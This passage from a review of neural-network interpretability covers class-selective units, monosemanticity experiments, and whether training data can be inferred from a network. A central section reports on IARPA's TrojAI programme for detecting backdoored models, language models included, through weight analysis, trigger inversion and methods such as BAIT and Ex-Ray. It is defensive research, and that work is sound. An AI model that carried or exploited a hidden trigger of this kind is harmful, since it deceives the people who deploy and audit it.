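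The comparison also shows that the final value is weak evidence of earlier values. Someone who measured an index of 0.25 in the second module of a finished network could not tell whether it had once been much higher unless they had checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

Layers of a language model can also lose information about a class during training. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, trained probes to recognise a text's language from the activations of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. After 1,000 training steps, the probes worked well in every layer. After 400,000 steps, their accuracy had fallen in the first layer, to 57 per cent, and in the middle layers, but not in the last layers. Over the same period, the neurons that best detected a given concept, such as "house", became more similar across languages.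 The probes measure the information in a whole layer, so they do not show that single units became less selective.

Selectivity for other properties develops differently. *IRIS* (2026) tracks units selective for line orientation in a vision transformer. The early layers acquired this selectivity very early in training and kept it, while the deeper layers gradually lost it. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a dimension that at first responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers, and later in nearly all layers. Although this is only one example, it shows that selectivity doesn't always recede.

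### Related experiments on transformers

Leavitt and Morcos caution that their results concern only convolutional networks trained to classify images. In the closest comparable experiment on transformers, Wang, Di and colleagues (*Learning from Emergence*, 2023) tried to suppress monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one feature. They measured monosemanticity without class labels, as the squared difference between a neuron's current activation and its average, divided by the variance of its activations, so a rare, strong response gives a high value.

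Replacing a neuron's high activation with its average can cause training to increase the underlying activation. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 1 and an activation of 7 for pictures of cats. If the later layers receive 1 instead of 7, the training signal acts to raise the value again and can push the underlying activation from 7 to 8. Wang and colleagues therefore also reverse the training signal for that neuron, so that it lowers the activation from 7 to 6 instead.

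With this method, BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, rose from 79.6 to 80.2, and to 80.5 after further tuning. Three sizes of Swin, a vision transformer, gained between 0.1 and 0.3 points on ImageNet with tuning. These small gains are consistent with the result for ResNet18. It is unclear how much the method changed the neurons. In Swin, the measure fell by an average of 0.013 per cent per update, compared with 0.003 per cent in ordinary training. Such changes could add up over many updates, but this average does not show that the finished model had noticeably fewer monosemantic neurons.

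Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, recommend the opposite. They found no consistent relationship between monosemanticity and size in GPT-2-type models. They then trained Llama models on people's preferences between answers, adding a term to the loss that made activations less correlated, and report that this term improved results. They treat low correlation as a sign of monosemanticity, but activations can also be uncorrelated in a distributed code. The two studies used different measures at different stages of training, so their results could both be correct, and neither study directly tested class selectivity.

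More recent work restricts the connections between units instead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. The part of the network needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with a similar loss. Making the weights sparser reduced capability, but making the models larger improved both capability and interpretability. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the approach still requires much more computation than ordinary training, and it is hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

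### "Not needed" and "not used"

In a 2020 blog post about Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, Meta AI argued that if networks without "cat neurons" can recognise cats just as well, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons. This does not follow for a network that has cat neurons. A traffic-sign network trained on grey photographs might recognise stop signs perfectly by their shape. This would show that red is not needed, but not that a network trained on colour photographs ignores it. Only an intervention on the colour-trained network can show whether it uses red.

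The low-selectivity networks work differently from ordinary ones. The canonical correlation analysis showed that they differ by more than a rotation, and Meta AI reports that networks with less selectivity are more robust to blur and noise but easier to fool with deliberately manipulated images. Two networks can therefore have similar accuracy on ordinary test images without recognising the classes in the same way.

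Direct evidence also shows that ordinary networks use some of their selective units. Removing the waterfall unit from an AlexNet lowered its accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and in the last module of ResNet-50, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones. In language models, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* reports that removing the Rosetta neurons sharply reduces performance. These neurons are more selective than the rest on average, but they were chosen because they have counterparts in other models, so the damage may not be due to their selectivity.

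The researchers used the activation of just one of these neurons, in Pythia-6.9B, to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several programming languages, with an F1-score of 0.98. This is strong evidence that the neuron's activation carries information about whether code is JavaScript, but it does not show that Pythia uses the neuron to process JavaScript.

The penalised ResNet18 networks may still have had cat neurons, because the published values are averages across units. A mean index of 0.12 could come from a network in which a tenth of the units have an index of 0.9 and the rest about 0.03. This is less of a concern for CIFAR-10, where the mean was 0.01, so at most about one unit in 90 could have an index of 0.9.

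*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) concludes more cautiously from the same experiments that selectivity is not necessary for better performance. This is enough to refute the general claim that a network needs class-selective units to recognise classes accurately.

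## Tests on models whose training data are known

The origin claim is about a network's history, which we cannot fully determine from its units. If a traffic-sign network classifies stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs, an attacker may have tampered with the training photographs, or yellow stickers may have been common on speed-limit signs in untampered photographs. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the training data contained.

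Nobody fully knows what most large models were trained on, because the datasets are often secret and too big for anyone to check. Researchers therefore run experiments on models whose training data they chose themselves or at least partly know. These experiments can show whether a known change in the data changes the network. They can also show whether someone who has only the network can work out what the data contained, which is what an audit requires. Working backwards is harder, because different data can produce the same pattern in the network.

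### Detecting trojans in withheld models

TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, is by far the largest of these experiments. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models, ranging from tiny networks that recognise malicious files to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and gave roughly half of them a trojan. According to Reese and colleagues, research teams received some labelled models for development in each round and submitted a trojan detector as a finished program. NIST ran the program on models the teams had never seen, without an internet connection or help from the team. Most rounds also had a third set of models to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the second set through repeated submissions.

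A detector outputs a probability that a model contains a trojan. NIST first ranked the detectors by cross-entropy, which gives confident mistakes a very high loss. For a clean model, the loss is 0.69 if the detector outputs 0.5, 2.3 if it outputs 0.9, and infinite if it outputs 1.0. One detector had an average loss of 6.19, although it ranked the models clearly better than chance. The programme later switched to the AUC, which here is the probability that a random trojaned model gets a higher score than a random clean one.

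The two main approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for trojans without running the model. A classifier trained on models labelled as clean or trojaned uses either the weights themselves or statistics of them, such as the extremes and average in each layer. Trigger inversion searches for a small input change that moves many inputs from their correct class to another, and treats an unusually small and effective change as a sign of a trojan.

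The table gives AUC values from the programme's final report. The linear classifier's values are the best of seven settings, and a dash means the report lists no value.

| Models in the round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier on weights | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
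| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Large language models, April 2024 | – | – | 1.00 |

The most informative comparison is between the two rounds with object detectors, which locate things in a picture. The 2022 round used two network designs and one image collection, while the 2023 round used more designs and several collections. The number of labelled models was similar (144 and 121). The linear classifier's score fell from 0.96 to almost chance level, while trigger inversion's fell by only 0.03. The linear classifier had probably learned signs of trojans specific to the two designs in the 2022 round rather than signs that trojans share across designs. Tests across other rounds also suggest this, though less consistently. One team's detector did well on the image classifiers of the third round and poorly on those of the second and fourth, but another team's submissions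 generalized better with each round.

Comparing weights across networks is also hard because the units of separately trained networks do not correspond one to one. One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size, which discards their original order. In a separate collection of models trained from random weights, sorting raised the linear classifier's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. In the September 2022 round, where the models started from pretrained networks, sorting lowered the AUC for all three designs.

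Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even when the dataset and the type of trigger stayed the same. Reese and colleagues suggest that a larger network has more room for a trojan's traces, but they advise caution because a larger model also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled models to learn from, and because some network designs show trojans more clearly than others. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially for the larger models of the later rounds, but it needs far more computation. Some existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one object detector, when the time limit was ten minutes. A team led from Purdue University had to redesign the search to finish in a few hundred seconds.

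Two teams reached a perfect AUC in the 2024 round for language models. The Purdue team's method, BAIT, searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model then continues with the same text whatever the prompt. The round had 12 test models. If half of them contained trojans, a random ranking would be perfect about once in 924 attempts, so luck is unlikely, but 12 models are too few to estimate how often the method fails. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on a larger set of 125 language models, most of which the team had prepared itself.

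Despite these scores, Reese and colleagues describe the security of language models as an unsolved problem. Language models have an enormous number of possible inputs, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, whereas BAIT relies on the hidden output being a fixed text. Because detectors can always miss a trojan, the programme also studied how to remove trojans from models. Reese and colleagues cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and others to argue that removal may avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection, although complete removal is also unsolved.

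### Whether successful detectors used class responses

None of the weight-analysis or trigger-inversion methods in the final report detects tampering from how selectively hidden units respond to ordinary classes. The NIST utilization study does compare responses to classes, but it describes changes in utilization as a possible "coarse indicator" of tampering and reports no detection score.

Some methods use the classes indirectly. A team from the University of California San Diego examined the weights that lead from the last hidden layer to the class scores, without recording any activations. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one class, a much wider range of features has to count toward that class than toward the others, so its weights tend to have an unusually large sum.

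Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue team, comes closest to a class-level explanation. It checks triggers that a different scanner has already found. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes the network classify stop signs as speed limit signs. Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons in one layer that separates the two classes, meaning that swapping these neurons' activations between the classes also swaps the network's predictions. It then finds the corresponding set for stop signs with and without the pattern. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern imitates an ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray dismisses it as natural.

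Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17 to 41 per cent, another by 25 per cent and a third by 2 to 15 per cent. Knowing how a network separates two classes therefore helps to judge a suspicious trigger. But Ex-Ray tests which neurons the network uses, as well as which ones respond to a class.

### Clean models that look trojaned

Ex-Ray is needed because a network can have a weakness that resembles a trojan even though nobody tampered with it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, or natural vulnerabilities when they want to avoid implying intent. In their example, a network sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases rarely do, so the network may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. Someone who knew this could disguise a base by building a soccer field on it.

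They propose to measure such a weakness by how much more often the network is wrong about a class when one irrelevant property changes:

$$\text{ACE}(z' \to z \mid y) = E[M \mid Z = z,\, Y = y] - E[M \mid Z = z',\, Y = y]$$

Here $M$ is 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right, $Y$ is the true class, and $Z$ is the property. In an invented example, the network is wrong about 5 per cent of bases without a soccer field and 45 per cent of bases with one, so the effect is 0.40. This difference measures the effect of the field only if the property is independent of the class and of all other properties, which Reese and colleagues call a strong assumption. The assumption would hold if a researcher added fields to pictures at random, but it is unlikely to hold in ordinary photographs, where bases with soccer fields may also be larger or closer to towns.

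False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. To find out whether natural trojans caused them, the evaluators picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged. In most rounds these made up 4 to 14 per cent of the clean models. They had often gone through stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately altered inputs. In the fifth round, half of the 36 models picked out had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use. This does not prove that the models had natural trojans, because detectors may do badly on models trained on unusual data. The Purdue team found that natural triggers were common in models without adversarial training, such as those of the second round, but only 2 of that round's 72 clean models were among those picked out.

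The evaluators ran a more direct test on the traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round, searching for small patches that would change a network's answer when placed on a sign. In trojaned networks, they sometimes found the planted trigger. The other patches, which exploited natural weaknesses, succeeded about equally often in clean and trojaned networks. The strongest of them worked at most about 80 per cent of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the scores in this round.

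The test distinguishes planted from natural triggers by how reliably they work, so it would not help with a trojan that works only some of the time. The evaluators could check their conclusion only because they knew which networks they had tampered with. An auditor who found a patch that worked 70 per cent of the time in an unknown network would have no record showing whether it was planted.

### Networks trained on shuffled labels

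A researcher can shuffle the training labels, as in the randomization tests of saliency maps, instead of adding a hidden behaviour. This forces the network to memorise the labels. Morcos and colleagues shuffled the labels of some or all training images for a small network for handwritten digits, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

They then set more and more units to zero, in ten different random orders, and measured accuracy on the training images, because shuffled labels make accuracy on new images meaningless. All the networks started close to 100 per cent. Those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly faster, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster loss. Adding random noise to every unit in the two smaller networks had the same effect. Morcos and colleagues describe this as greater reliance on single directions,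 a term that includes single units.

The experiment doesn't show that each memorised image is stored in its own unit, although the phrase could suggest this. Morcos and colleagues expected the result because memorising many unrelated labels takes more of a network's capacity than learning a rule, so a random disturbance is more likely to hit something the network uses. Memorised answers may also beat the other classes by a smaller margin, in which case almost any disturbance would change them. To test whether particular units hold particular images, a researcher would have to find the units whose removal changes the answer for one memorised image, then check that the answers for other images stay the same.

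Networks trained with dropout to classify digits tolerated the removal of about as many units as dropout had switched off during training, whether or not their labels were shuffled. When more units were removed, performance fell much faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that dropout can lead a memorising network to copy information to other units, but that nothing in training encourages more copies than dropout requires.

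Because the researchers set the labels themselves, this is good evidence that the training data caused the fragility. But fragility alone does not show that a network was trained on wrong labels. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of one design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The five that did worst on new images were more sensitive to removals than the five that did best.

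Fragility when units are removed may still be a useful warning that a network will do badly on new images, and measuring it doesn't require knowing which classes the units respond to. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 different training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new images. When Morcos and colleagues used robustness to choose among 48 settings, they picked one of the five best 83 per cent of the time. In a network trained to recognise digits, robustness began to fall during training when the losses on training images and new images started to diverge.

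### Recognising training texts from active neurons

For language models, the most specific question about origin is whether a given text was in the training data. Publishers want to know this for copyright reasons, and developers want to know whether test questions have leaked into training. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2025) treats "seen in training" and "unseen" as two classes and looks for neurons that activate more for one of them. (This is a different team from the one that selected language neurons by their entropy.)

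Their method, NA-PDD, starts from 100 texts that the model has seen and 100 that it has not. It counts a neuron as active if its activation exceeds 1. A neuron that is active at least slightly more than 1.5 times as often for seen texts is a "member" neuron, and one with the opposite preference is a "non-member" neuron. For instance, a neuron that is active for 60 of the seen texts and 30 of the unseen ones is a member neuron. The method keeps the ten layers in which member neurons most outnumber non-member neurons, and computes for a new text $x$

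$$R(x) = \frac{\bar{s}_{mem}(x)}{\bar{s}_{non}(x)}$$

where $\bar{s}_{mem}(x)$ is the share of member neurons that the text activates, averaged over these layers, and $\bar{s}_{non}(x)$ is the same for non-member neurons. If a text activates half of the member neurons and 40 per cent of the non-member neurons, $R$ is 1.25. The method classifies the text as seen if $R$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

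The table gives the AUC in per cent, where guessing scores 50. Each cell has two values because Tang and colleagues tested two models on each collection: TinyLLaMA-1.1B and OpenLLaMA-13B on the scientific abstracts, and Pythia-2.8B and OPT-6.7B on the rest. The last column shows the best score among nine other methods for each model.

| Unseen texts | NA-PDD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 57.2 / 59.3 | 55.9 / 59.0 |
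| Wikipedia articles newer than the model | 75.8 / 71.6 | 69.8 / 68.1 |
| News articles translated into French and back | 92.4 / 92.1 | 71.0 / 76.6 |
| News articles with 15% of tokens masked and refilled by a model | 98.8 / 95.2 | 81.3 / 82.3 |
| News articles reworded by a language model | 99.6 / 99.7 | 90.7 / 90.1 |

A well-known weakness of the Wikipedia result is that the seen articles are older than the unseen ones and so mention different people and events. A classifier might therefore sort many of them correctly from their text alone, without using the language model. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Duan and others and Maini and Suri, and built the news collection to avoid it. All its articles date from August 2017. The researchers left half unchanged as the seen texts and had other models rewrite the rest, so the language models could not have seen those exact versions.

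This removes the difference in dates but introduces one in style, because the seen texts keep their original wording while every unseen text has passed through a translation program. The 100 unseen texts that NA-PDD learns from have the same machine style as the unseen texts in the test. Its "non-member" neurons may therefore respond to the program's odd word choices, whether or not the model has seen the original article.

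The scores fit this suspicion. They are above 92 only where the unseen texts are machine-made, and below 60 for scientific abstracts. Tang and colleagues suggest instead that technical texts are harder to memorise. On the translated articles, the simplest other method, which uses only how well the model predicts the text, scored 55.2 and 52.6. If the models had strongly memorised the originals, one might expect them to predict these clearly better than the translations, but translation may make a text more predictable and hide the difference.

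The study's other results do not establish whether NA-PDD detects memorisation or style. Its score on the translated articles rose with the size of the Pythia model, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but larger models may represent style better as well as memorise more. The score barely depended on the 1.5 threshold or on the number of layers beyond five, which shows only that the method is stable. All nine competing methods also use the language model, so the comparison does not show how well a classifier could do from the texts alone.

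A fair baseline would be an ordinary text classifier trained on the same 200 examples. If it also scored above 90, the news results would not be evidence of memory. A second control would apply NA-PDD to a language model that had certainly not trained on these articles, and the score should then fall to 50. The NIST traffic-sign study lacked this kind of control. The best control would use original articles that the developer had randomly left out of training, because they would not differ from the seen ones in date or style.

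An accusation of copyright infringement needs a very low rate of false positives. Even a valid AUC would not show whether the method achieves this, because the AUC averages over all possible thresholds. Tang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for having too many false positives for this purpose, but they report only the AUC for their own.

### From the network back to the data

The shuffled-label experiments have the best control, because the researchers changed the labels and could compare otherwise similar networks. They support a claim about where the whole network's fragility came from, but not about what any one unit responds to. Trojan detection shows that a detector can infer something about the training data of models it has never seen. However, the detectors usually depended on labelled examples of similar models, and most of them estimate only whether a trojan exists. A recovered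 trigger is more specific, because it describes something that may have been in the training data, but natural trojans can also produce a convincing trigger.

NA-PDD has the weakest control of the three designs, although it attempts the most specific inference, from active neurons to a single text. Its high scores on news articles do not yet show that the neurons' activity comes from training on a particular text, because the scores may reflect the rewriting. None of the three designs traces a class-selective unit to the images or texts of its class. The direct test is still to retrain the network without those examples, as Chen, Luo and Pan did for components of language models.
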